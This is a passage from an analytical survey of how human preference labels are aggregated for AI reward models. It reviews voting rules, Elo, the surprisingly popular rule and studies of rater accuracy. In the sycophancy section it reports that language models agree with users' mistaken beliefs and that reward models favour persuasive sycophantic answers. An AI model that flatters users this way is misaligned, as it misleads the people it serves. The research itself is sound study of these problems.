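where the developer chooses λ. This weight is never less than one half, so a unanimous comparison counts at most twice as much as an evenly split one.

Huang and colleagues report that their weighting gives better results than widely used training methods that treat all comparisons alike. This is some evidence that the weighting makes noisy labels more useful. But the gain could come from filtering out careless raters or giving less weight to contested items, without correcting mistakes the raters share, and a mistake on which all the raters agree gets the most weight.

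The researchers introduce "latent true preference" as the real difference in quality between two outputs, then add that they don't intend it to force a single objectively correct answer and that it serves to turn conflicting labels into one coherent signal. The second description fits the mathematics better, because the method looks for the hidden answers that best explain how raters agree and disagree. If most raters prefer confident replies whether or not they are accurate, those answers will probably favour confidence, and the raters who check facts will look unreliable.

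### Comparisons instead of labels

Raters can disagree about a label even when they see an item the same way. A strict rater may label a comment toxic when a lenient rater doesn't, although both would call it worse than a second comment. In *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023) tested whether asking raters to compare two items avoids this problem.

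They combined the comparisons with the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. If items A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that A wins is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Elo ratings use the Bradley-Terry model in different units. After each comparison, A's rating changes by k(S − E), where S is 1 if A wins and 0 if A loses, E is the predicted probability that A wins, and k sets the size of the step. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. An unexpected result therefore moves the ratings more than an expected one.

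The main test was a simulation with 512 items and 100 raters, who differed in how they perceived each item and in how strict they were. One method took a majority of three yes-or-no labels per item. The other collected comparisons and labelled an item positive if its final rating was above zero. Comparisons did better the more the raters differed in strictness. When the raters differed mainly in their perceptions, or when some answered at random, the two methods did about equally well for the same number of judgements. In those cases, comparisons did better only when the developer collected more of them.

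Part of this advantage comes from how the simulation was set up. Elo ratings that start at zero always average zero, so the method places the line between toxic and non-toxic at the average comment, which is also where the simulation put the true line. If only one comment in twenty were toxic, the same rule would label far too many as toxic. Comparisons show which of two comments is worse, but not whether either is bad enough to remove, so a developer who needs to know that needs other information to set the cutoff.

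Narimanzadeh and colleagues also gave the raters a shared bias. Half of the items had an irrelevant feature, such as the ethnicity visible in a profile photo, that shifted most raters' perceptions in the same direction. Both methods reproduced the bias, though it was generally much smaller with comparisons. The researchers say neither method removes it, because both are meant to estimate the average rater's view. They define the correct label as that average view without the unwanted feature's influence, so their results concern consensus more than quality. Most preference data already consist of comparisons, so developers already have this benefit. Switching to comparisons matters more when developers ask raters for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a reply is harmful.

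### Asking raters what others will say

Raters may know something about their colleagues' mistakes that their own votes don't show. *SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026) describes a method that Prelec, Seung and McCoy introduced in 2017 to use this knowledge. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

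Suppose 100 raters compare two replies, one of which supports its claims with a web link that leads nowhere. Seventy don't click the link. They prefer that reply and expect 90% of raters to do the same. Thirty click it and prefer the other reply, but they know that most people don't click, so they expect 75% to choose the reply with the link. The average prediction for that reply is

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 75% = 85.5%.

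It actually gets 70%. The other reply gets 30% when raters predicted 14.5%, so it wins, although most raters voted against it.

The rule can work because raters' predictions give it a baseline. Suppose raters know that 90% of people prefer a confident reply when it is accurate, and 70% still do when it is inaccurate. A rater who isn't sure whether the reply is accurate will predict something between 70% and 90%. The rule picks the confident reply if it is accurate, because 90% is more than predicted, and the other reply if it is inaccurate, because 70% is less than predicted. It finds the better output in both cases, whereas the majority prefers the confident reply even when it is inaccurate.

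Of the methods considered so far, this one has the best chance of correcting a mistake that most raters share. It depends on some raters seeing the mistake, so that an output gets more votes when it is better than when it is worse, and on raters having a realistic idea of how others vote. If nobody clicks the link, the votes and predictions are the same whether it works or not, so the rule cannot detect a broken link.

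The rule can also overturn a correct majority. Suppose 80% of raters choose the better output and expect 95% of raters to agree with them. The other 20% know their view is unusual and expect 60% of raters to choose the better output. The average prediction for the better output is then 88%. Because its actual share is only 80%, the rule picks the worse output. A minority with eccentric taste can produce the same votes and predictions as a minority with expert knowledge, because both know they are outnumbered.

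Hosseini and colleagues tested a ranking version of the rule on 1,152 online workers. The workers ordered countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price, four or five at a time, and many also predicted the most common answer. The researchers then combined the answers into rankings of 50 or 36 items and scored how well these matched the true order, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 no relation.

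The comparison used standard voting rules with and without the workers' predictions. When workers ranked four items and predicted the full ranking, the predictions raised the score from 0.40 to 0.62 under Maximin, which judges an item by its weakest head-to-head result, and from 0.13 to 0.54 under Copeland, which counts head-to-head wins. When workers chose their top three of five items and predicted a full ranking, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.92 under Maximin and from 0.08 to 0.85 under Copeland. Without predictions, Copeland scored much lower than Maximin on the same kind of votes. Some of its gain therefore probably reflects how badly it suited these data, but the gains under Maximin are also large.

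These questions favour the method, since some workers will know the answer and most people can guess what others believe about the size of Russia. Whether raters can predict how others will judge two long replies about tax law is less clear. Hosseini and colleagues suggest using such data to train reward models, but their experiments don't include AI outputs. The method also needs a second question for every item and enough raters to measure the vote shares. In a panel of three, each vote is 33% of the total, so the panel could not measure a gap between 14.5% and 30%.

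*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) reports that when language models were the voters, the surprisingly popular rule did no better than a simple majority. It suggests this is because capable models have weaker systematic biases for the rule to exploit. Kohli's nine AI judges often made the same mistakes, which casts some doubt on that explanation. Another possible reason is the source of the predictions. The paper's formula uses the probability that one model gives a particular answer, given another model's answer. If a developer estimates those probabilities from the models' past answers alone, they add no information that wasn't already in the votes.

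### Letting unsure raters abstain

Raters usually have to choose even when they have no idea which output is better. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, proves a jury theorem for voters who may abstain. Each voter first works through a series of practice tasks and learns after each one whether they were right. They use this record to estimate their competence, meaning their probability of being right, and vote on the final task only if they are confident enough that it exceeds one half. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1, provided that average competence across the whole group stays above one half by a fixed margin and that competent voters have at least a fixed minimum chance of voting.

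In the simulations, half the voters had competence 0.75 and half 0.35, for an average of 0.55, and each did 19 practice tasks. Suppose voters start with no view of their own competence and vote only if they think it more likely than not that their competence is above chance. They will then vote if they got at least ten practice tasks right. About 99% of the good voters and 9% of the bad ones do, which raises the average competence of those who vote to about 0.72. In a group of 50, the majority of those who vote is right about 99% of the time, compared with about 73% if all 50 had to vote.

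Karge found that groups with abstention also did better when voters initially misjudged their own ability, because the practice tasks corrected them. A very strict threshold made groups do worse, because even voters with competence 0.75 could not be sure enough of themselves after 19 tasks, and too few voted.

The gain comes from the feedback, which requires practice tasks with known answers. A developer with these answers could also use them to calculate weights for the raters, but the ratings alone provide neither the feedback nor the weights. Without feedback, raters can only abstain when they feel unsure, and a rater who hasn't noticed that a link is dead has no reason to feel unsure about it.

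Karge also assumes that voters err independently and that each has the same competence on every task. In the example with misleading items, a rater is right 62% of the time overall, so about 86% of raters would pass the same test. On a misleading item, those who vote would still be wrong 70% of the time, because their practice record measures their average accuracy and doesn't identify which items will mislead them.

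## How accurate are human raters of AI outputs?

Researchers measure raters' competence by counting how often a rater's judgements match gold labels, which are answers treated as correct because a test, a proof or a careful expert has checked them. Gold labels are expensive, and many come from experts, who also make mistakes.

Majority voting improves the labels on ordinary items and worsens them on misleading ones, and a single figure for rater accuracy can hide this difference. We therefore need to know which kinds of item a typical rater gets right more than half the time.

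### Factual errors in confident text

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether crowd workers notice errors in AI-written news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They generated 1,500 outputs with five language models. For some outputs, they gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or assertive, or to use simple or complex language; the rest had no such instruction. One group of crowd workers marked the errors in each output, a second rated its overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and complex it was. The researchers then labelled 300 of the outputs themselves, about 60 for each instruction, and treated these as expert labels.

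| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Misstates the prompt, crowd | Misstates the prompt, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

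The crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, whatever instruction the model was given, and the gap was widest for assertive text. Even if every error they reported was real, they caught only about 9% of the factual errors in assertive outputs, compared with 21% when the model had no instruction and 57% when it sounded cautious. These shares are rough because the researchers labelled only some of the outputs.

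Voting may have lowered these shares. In an earlier experiment in the same study, the researchers combined four workers' marks by taking the most common one. If they did the same here, and each worker independently caught 30% of the errors, the combined label would have caught only about 22%. A typical worker probably missed more factual errors than they caught, so voting probably made the labels for outputs with errors less accurate.

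Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. With about 60 outputs per instruction, one output changes the researchers' error rate by almost two percentage points, so differences between the rates in that column are uncertain. The gap between the crowd's error rates and the researchers' is much larger than that.

The workers may have lacked time more than ability. They were asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs, at a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker probably spent less than three minutes checking two outputs for seven kinds of error. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) also describes fact-checking AI outputs as already difficult for people. An AI assistant made its raters more accurate, but they relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its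 own verdict, confidence and explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

### When a missed error becomes a wrong choice

A rater who misses an error may still choose the better output for some other reason. Suppose one of two replies contains a factual error and is worse because of it. Let d be the probability that a rater notices the error and therefore rejects that reply. Let g be the probability that a rater who doesn't notice it picks the better reply anyway. Then

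competence = d + (1 − d)g.

If raters who miss the error choose at random, they pick the better reply half the time (g = 0.5), and competence stays above 50% however rarely raters notice errors. It falls below 50% only if something else about the worse reply attracts the raters who miss the error. If those raters pick the better reply 30% of the time (g = 0.3), raters overall must notice the error at least 29% of the time for competence to reach 50%. If they notice it 18% of the time, their competence is 43%, and a majority of three independent raters is right 39% of the time.

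Assertiveness could be what attracts raters. Hosking and colleagues found that an output's overall quality rating had a correlation of 0.68 with its assertiveness and 0.53 with its complexity. If the assertiveness and quality ratings jointly follow a normal distribution, the more assertive of two random outputs has the higher quality rating about 74% of the time.

These correlations do not show that raters were mistaken. As the researchers point out, assertive replies may really be better, or raters may see good replies as assertive. Refusals may also contribute to the correlations, since they are neither assertive nor helpful, and the instruction to sound cautious raised their share from 3.5% to 24%. The error counts are better evidence of bias, because the crowd reported fewer factual errors in assertive outputs than in uninstructed ones, while the researchers found slightly more.

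Tone also seems to affect judgements that require no outside knowledge. The crowd found repetition in 1.2% of assertive outputs, compared with 10.5% for the researchers, and in 3.2% of complex outputs, compared with 15.2%. With no instruction, the figures were much closer, at 3.2% for the crowd and 5.1% for the researchers.

### Errors that raters notice

Crowd workers were very good at spotting replies that had nothing to do with the prompt. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a normal output with one that the same model had written for a different prompt, and raters gave the misplaced output the lower score more than 97% of the time. Raters may find it harder to spot a reply that drifts off topic halfway through. However, the crowd and the researchers reported similar rates of irrelevant material in ordinary outputs, within about four percentage points under every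 instruction. Their rates for contradictions and failures to follow formatting requirements also differed by less than five points. These similar rates don't prove that the two groups flagged the same outputs.

Refusals are also easy to recognise. Crowd workers' chance-corrected agreement was 0.94 on whether an output refused a reasonable request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. The researchers don't report expert labels for refusals, so the 0.94 shows agreement rather than accuracy. But raters can usually identify a refusal just by reading the reply, so shared mistakes seem unlikely.

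Refusals lowered overall quality scores more than any other kind of error, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered them much less. Part of the reason may be that raters knowingly forgive factual errors. They also can't mark a reply down for an error they haven't noticed.

Asking raters about each kind of error separately does not fully solve this. The workers reported more factual errors and contradictions in outputs paired with the wrong prompt, although the pairing doesn't make a text less accurate or consistent. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression first and let it influence their answers about specific errors. If so, separate ratings for accuracy and relevance may both reflect that overall impression.

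### Convincing answers that agree with the user

Raters may also reward sycophancy, a model's habit of seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this at Anthropic with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only ten per cent of their brains. For each, an AI model wrote one paragraph explaining why the belief was wrong and another arguing convincingly that it was right. Five crowd workers, instructed not to look anything up, then chose between the two paragraphs, giving 1,330 comparisons in total.

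The workers tended to prefer the truthful paragraph, but less reliably when the misconceptions were harder to recognise. A reward model in the same study scored the sycophantic paragraph above a one-line denial 95% of the time, and above a full explanation 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

The test was hard in some ways, because the researchers had the model write 4,096 paragraphs in favour of each misconception and used a reward model to select the most appealing one. They describe no such selection for the truthful paragraphs. Most raters still chose the truth, which is a fairly good sign for rater accuracy on subjects where people have some general knowledge.

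The decline on harder items is more difficult to interpret because some of the supposed misconceptions may be true, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. They ranked difficulty by the probability that another AI model, Claude 2, assigned to each misconception being true. The hardest group includes "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease" and "all rocks are solid", which a sensible rater might defend. The raters may therefore have been wrong less often on the hardest items than the labels suggest.

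The raters also did not hold the beliefs in question, so the experiment tests whether people can resist a persuasive falsehood more than whether they enjoy being agreed with. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which users themselves talked to sycophantic models. Users rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic models more. These ratings don't measure how often users preferred a false answer to a true one.

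Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters reward agreement with the user, using 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to label how the two replies in each comparison differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a regression to estimate how much each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply won, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, so a preference for agreement would matter mainly when raters had few other reasons to choose between the replies.

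### Public votes on chatbots

Agreeing with a user is only a fault if the user is wrong, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated claims that deserve agreement from those that don't. They studied the Anthropic data, the comparisons that Zhang and colleagues gathered in five countries, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. An AI grader classified each user claim as valid, invalid, contested or another type, and scored every reply from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit agreement). On 299 test examples, the grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

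The table shows how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Source of comparisons | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid raters | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena voters | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Paid raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

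Chatbot Arena voters showed a weak overall preference for agreement. The two replies were equally agreeable in 52% of votes, and when they differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time. Voters may have preferred agreement on valid factual claims simply because they recognised the right answer.

Invalid moral claims are more worrying, such as when a user asks for reassurance after treating a friend badly. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply to such claims by 23.4 points, while the other two groups had little preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people on a public site may vote for the reply they personally like, while the raters in five countries may have thought more about values. The voters may also have had a personal stake in the answer, unlike the paid workers who were playing a user.

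A gentle correction scores as more agreeable than a blunt one, so voters who prefer the more agreeable reply to these claims aren't always picking the worse one. On Chatbot Arena, preferred replies were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to wrongly endorse a claim. These results also depend on which moral claims an AI grader labeled invalid.

Raters can also favour length and layout. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with output length until repetition became a problem. They also cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. However, 48% of ChatGPT's answers were free of errors, so people could have preferred them 39% of the time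 without ever choosing a wrong answer.

A voting site can try to remove the effect of length from its rankings by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ × (length of A's reply − length of B's reply)).

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two chatbots, and γ measures how much voters favour longer replies. The site estimates all of these from the votes and ranks chatbots by s alone. It can add similar terms for headings, lists or bold text. The correction works well if voters favour long replies merely for being long, but it penalises thorough chatbots if longer replies tend to win because they are more complete. Researchers cannot tell from the votes alone which is the case. The correction also changes only the ranking, so a developer who trains on the individual votes still has the uncorrected labels.

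### Crowd workers and professionals

The comparison between crowd workers and experts is clearer in translation, because a professional translator can say exactly which words are wrong. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-examined the results of WMT 2020, a contest for translation systems. They used ten sets of translations from English to German and ten from Chinese to English, including some by people. For each language pair, six professional translators marked up to five errors per segment of text, with each segment judged by three of them. A major error counted for five points and most minor errors for one.

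Freitag and colleagues treated these marks as the standard and compared them with three sets of simpler ratings. One came from the contest. For the other two, crowd workers and a separate group of professionals scored each segment from 0 to 6. Ten sets of translations form 45 pairs, and the table shows how many each group put in the same order as the error marks did. The contest's Chinese-English ratings covered only nine sets, which form 36 pairs.

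| Ratings | Raters | Ratings per segment | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | 100 researchers and translators (German); 115 crowd workers (Chinese) | 0.47 and 0.86 | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Crowd, 0–6 scale | 276 (German); 70 (Chinese) | 1 | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Professionals, 0–6 scale | 6 for each language pair | 3 | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45, with one tie |

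For Chinese to English, the contest's crowd ratings matched the professionals' order on 18 of 36 pairs, which is what random rankings would achieve on average. Ten of the 18 disagreements were between machines, and the other eight involved the one human translation that the ratings covered. The crowd workers ranked it last, but it scored well ahead of every machine on the professionals' error marks. Another group of crowd workers, using the 0 to 6 scale, ranked a machine first and the same human translation seventh.

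Random mistakes should largely cancel out over the 2,000 Chinese segments, so the crowd workers probably shared a bias. They may have missed errors of meaning in fluent text. Freitag and colleagues cite earlier research in which crowd workers were more accepting of subtle translation errors. The scores are consistent with this, since the crowd gave every Chinese-English system between 4.83 and 5.11, while professionals gave them between 3.89 and 4.34. But the crowd's scores were so close together that chance could also have affected the order.

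One of the German translations, an existing translation reworded as freely as possible, suggests another bias. It ranked third by the professionals' error marks, behind two other human translations, but crowd workers ranked it fifth, behind two machine translations, and the contest's raters ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues conclude that raters without the right training favour literal translations, which are easier to check. The contest's raters for German were researchers and translators, so some relevant background was evidently not enough.

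The German results are more favourable to the crowd, whose rankings matched the professionals' on 41 of 45 pairs of systems. Ranking whole systems is a much easier test than making single comparisons. When the two groups of professionals scored individual segments, the rank correlation between their scores was only about 0.5, which means that, ignoring ties, they put two segments in the same order about 75% of the time.

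The machines in that contest date from 2020, but crowd workers and experts also disagree in recent comparisons of chatbot replies. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons and could call a tie. On 2,885 comparisons, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two pairs gave different labels on 23.6% of these comparisons and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

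The opposite choices do not show that experts judge differently from crowd workers. Leaving ties aside, suppose each of the four raters independently picked the better reply 82% of the time. On items where both pairs agreed internally, the pairs would still choose opposite winners about 9% of the time, because both members of one pair would sometimes be wrong. Measuring the effect of expertise would require comparing how often expert and crowd pairs disagree with how often two pairs from the same group disagree.

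We can't assume the experts were right, either. The two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time. On a second dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 similar items. Three AI judges all agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, which is better evidence of a real difference between the groups. An AI judge may therefore look better when a developer checks it against crowd labels than against expert labels.

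On both datasets, the experts' labels ranked the six chatbots in the same order as the crowd's or the authors' labels did. Jha cautions against relying much on this agreement. Changing the raters typically moved a chatbot's win rate by about two percentage points, which affects the ranking only when two chatbots have similar win rates. Jha estimates that changing the raters would alter a ranking of six chatbots 28% of the time and a ranking of ten 86% of the time. Even a stable ranking is weak evidence that the labels on individual items, which a reward model learns from, are accurate.

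### Code and work that takes longer to check

Automatic checks can supply the gold labels for computer code. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), 18 software developers compared pairs of short programs, three developers per pair. In 660 pairs, one program was correct and the other failed its tests. In another 352, both worked but one needed fewer processor instructions. In a further 207, one program had a security flaw that an automatic analyser could detect.

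| Question | Source of the gold label | Majority of three right | Single developer, if errors were independent | Developers reporting "very high" confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which program is correct? | Tests | 84.9% | About 75% | 31.8% |
| Which is faster? | Instruction count | 74.9% | About 67% | 11.3% |
| Which is more secure? | Automatic analyser | 59.7% | About 56% | 19.2% |

If the developers made some of the same mistakes, a single developer's accuracy was closer to the majority's than the table suggests. Either way, a typical developer was clearly better than chance at finding the correct program, but only a little better than chance at finding the secure one. The security figure may be somewhat too low, because an automatic analyser can be wrong about which program is safer. The correct programs were all written by people and the faulty ones by AI, so developers might have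 told them apart by style, which could have inflated the correctness figure somewhat.

These were favourable conditions for the raters. Two-thirds of the developers had computer science degrees, 95% had more than two years of programming experience, and each spent 7.8 minutes on a typical pair. They could also test whether a program worked, but judging speed or security takes more specialised knowledge. By default, the researchers removed comments from these programs, since comments should not affect which program is better. They also removed comments from some of the data for training AI judges, partly because comments written by AI may make faulty code "sound right", as an assertive tone can in prose.

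The developers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. More of them felt very confident about security than about speed, although they were less accurate on security. None of them reported low confidence on any of the three questions, so letting unsure raters abstain would not help much here.

None of these studies had raters judge long programs, mathematical proofs or research reports in the few minutes that a labelling project might allow. The formula for competence suggests roughly how well they would do. Suppose one of two long proofs has a single flaw, equally likely to be anywhere in it. A rater has time to check a quarter of the proof and notices the flaw 80% of the time when they reach it, so d is 0.2. If the flawed proof is written more persuasively and g is 0.3, the rater's competence is 44%. With time to check half of the proof, it rises to 58%. In this invented example,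 the same rater does worse or better than chance depending on how much they have time to read.

### Competence by type of task

The table sorts these tasks by whether a typical rater is more likely to be right than wrong.

| Task | Typical rater's competence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a reply written for a different prompt | Far above one half | Firm for obvious cases: over 97% right in Hosking and colleagues |
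| Recognise a refusal | Probably far above one half | Fairly firm: very high agreement, but no expert labels |
| Pick the correct one of two short programs | Clearly above one half for developers | Firm: tests supplied the gold labels in Liu and colleagues |
| Pick the faster of two working programs | Above one half for developers | Fairly firm, though from one study |
| Reject a persuasive defence of a common misconception | Above one half | Moderate: 1,330 comparisons in Sharma and colleagues, with some doubtful gold labels |
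| Reject a defence of an obscure misconception | Lower, possibly near one half | Weak: the gold labels are least certain here |
| Pick the more secure of two short programs | Slightly above one half for developers | Moderate: one study, with an automatic analyser as the standard |
| Rank Chinese-English translation systems | Near one half for crowd workers, far above it for professionals | Fairly firm for rankings in Freitag and colleagues, but weak for single comparisons |
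| Notice a factual error in an assertive reply | Below one half when there is an error | Moderate: a large gap, but the researchers supplied the expert labels |
| Choose a cautious, accurate reply over an assertive, inaccurate one | Probably below one half when few raters notice the error | Weak: inferred from missed errors and the appeal of assertive text |
| Reject a reply that endorses the user's invalid moral claim | Possibly below one half for public voters | Weak: depends on an AI grader in Bhattacharjee and colleagues |
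| Find a flaw in a long program, proof or research report within minutes | Unknown | None from these studies |

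## What does a reward model learn from divided or voted labels?

When raters disagree, fitting a reward model to their labels resolves the disagreement much as a voting rule settles an election. The way the developer prepares the labels determines which voting rule the fitting resembles.

Suppose raters compare three answers, A, B and C, to the same question. From best to worst, 60% rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone prefers B to C, and 60% prefer A to both B and C.

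### Two ways to count the same judgements

The developer can enter every rater's judgement into training separately. If each pair gets the same number of comparisons, we can work out the order of the scores without running any training. Raising an output's score lowers the loss as long as raters chose that output more often than the current scores predict. Training therefore settles where predicted wins equal actual wins. For every output i,

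Σ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σ (share of raters who prefer i to j), summed over the other outputs j.

An output with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the output with the most actual wins must have the highest score. An output's average share of wins is its Borda count. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that Bradley-Terry scores rank outputs by Borda count, assuming unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any output any score.

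The developer can also have a large panel judge each pair and keep only the majority label. The three labels are then A over B, A over C and B over C. The same argument applies, but an output's wins are now the number of opponents it beats, which is its Copeland score. Xiao and colleagues prove that their majority-label loss ranks outputs by this number. Because the three labels never conflict, the gaps between the reward model's scores would keep widening with more training, so the developer has to stop early or penalise large scores.

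| Output | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A reward model trained on separate labels scores B highest, while one trained on majority labels scores A highest. The first model scores B about 0.31 above A, so it predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do. Three scores can't reproduce all three vote shares, and the best overall fit gets the order of A and B wrong because B does so well against C.

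Without C, A would score 0.41 higher than B. Whether C is in the data depends on what the language model happened to write and which pairs the developer sent to raters. If the developer collected fewer than a third as many comparisons of B with C as of each of the other pairs, A would again have the highest score.

### One label per comparison

An output that beats every other output by majority is called a Condorcet winner. A is one, but the Borda count ranks it second. RLHF can fail to rank such an output first, but Xiao and colleagues argue that it works so well in practice because developers usually collect one label per comparison. If exactly one rater judges each pair, every vote share is 0 or 1, and the Borda count and the Copeland score put the outputs in the same order. An output that won all its comparisons then gets the highest score, and if the labels fit a single ranking, the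 scores reproduce that ranking.

This result treats one person as the "majority". Suppose a different rater, drawn at random, judges each pair in the example. A beats both B and C 36% of the time, and B beats both A and C 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three get the same score. A is therefore the sole winner less often than B, although most raters prefer A to both B and C. If one rater judges all three pairs, as InstructGPT's contractors did when they ranked several outputs together, A comes first 60% of the time.

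The result also assumes that raters compare every pair of outputs to a prompt and that the scores for one prompt don't affect those for another. A real reward model generalises across prompts, so single labels on a thousand prompts that it can't tell apart act as vote shares of about 60%, 60% and 100%. B then gets the highest score again. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a by-product of saving money on labels.

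A reward model that always follows the true majority can still be inaccurate. If A is the reply with the dead link, majority labels will rank it first more reliably than separate labels do. This weakens the proposed explanation of RLHF's success, at least where success means correct answers.

### Which rule finds the best output?

If one of the three outputs is the best, neither rule is always more likely to find it. *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) points out that the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate than choosing the output that beats all others by majority. Condorcet had thought that this output was the most likely to be best.

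A panel of five shows why. Three raters rank the outputs A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Suppose, as Condorcet did, that each rater judges each pair independently and is right with probability p, and write o for the odds p/(1 − p). If every ranking is equally likely beforehand, its probability after the vote is proportional to o raised to the number of individual judgements that agree with it. The ranking A, B, C agrees with 11 of the 15 judgements, more than any other. But A is also best in the ranking A, C, B, which agrees with only 6, while the two rankings that put B first agree with 10 and 9. The chances that A and B are best are therefore in the ratio

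(o¹¹ + o⁶) : (o¹⁰ + o⁹).

B is more likely than A to be best if p is below about 0.59, and A is more likely if p is above it. When raters are barely better than chance, A's two 3–2 wins are weak evidence, and B's 5–0 win over C counts for more. At p = 0.7, A is about 1.7 times as likely as B to be best. With fifty raters who split in the same proportions, the threshold falls to about 0.51. Under Condorcet's assumptions, the Borda count therefore helps mainly when panels are small and comparisons are hard, as is common in labelling projects.

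Other assumptions about raters' errors give other answers. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, start from a voting rule and look for a pattern of errors under which the rule's winner is the output most likely to be best. For the Borda count with three outputs, they find one in which each rater puts the best output first, second or third with probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1. In the panel of five, three raters put A first and two put it last, so A's relative likelihood of being best is 4³ × 1² = 64. Two put B first and three put it second, so B's is 4² × 2³ = 128. B is now twice as likely as A to be best, because raters with this pattern of errors seldom put the best output last.

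No such pattern exists for Copeland's rule, provided that raters err independently and in the same way. If A is the most likely best output given one group's votes, and also given another group's votes, it must be the most likely given all the votes together, because the probabilities multiply. But Copeland's rule can rank A first in each group and B first when the groups are combined, because it counts which output won each pair and ignores the margin.

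This objection to majority labels is weaker than it may appear. If a panel is large enough for its majority to be right on every pair, the Copeland scores give the correct order, while the Borda count may not. Conitzer and Sandholm also show that if raters' errors can depend on one another, every rule picks the most likely winner under some pattern of errors. The existence of such a pattern is therefore little evidence for a rule unless real raters err that way, and a developer needs gold labels to check whether they do.

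Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more natural condition under which separate labels work. Suppose each rater perceives an output's true value plus a random error, and the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every output. Then, under mild technical conditions, ranking outputs by Borda count puts them in order of true value. The two orders can differ when some outputs divide raters more than others. In a simulation, the researchers numbered outputs from 0 to 1. Everyone valued outputs below 0.8 at their number, but from 0.8 upwards, half of the raters valued an output at twice its number and half valued it at zero. The average value rises steadily to 1, but the Borda count drops from about 0.9 for outputs numbered just below 0.8 to about 0.45 for those just above. The fitted scores followed the Borda count.

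Neither rule records how much is at stake in a vote. A rater who notices a dangerous dose and a rater who slightly prefers a friendlier tone each contribute one comparison. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from families with high incomes. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out grants for poorer students, who depend on that information. Majority labels don't solve this, because the wealthier users are the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the average value of outputs from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

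### Cycles and simple reward models

Majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third of raters rank three outputs A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can agree with all three majorities. If each pair is compared equally often, a reward model gives the three outputs the same score, whether it is trained on each rater's label or on the majority label.

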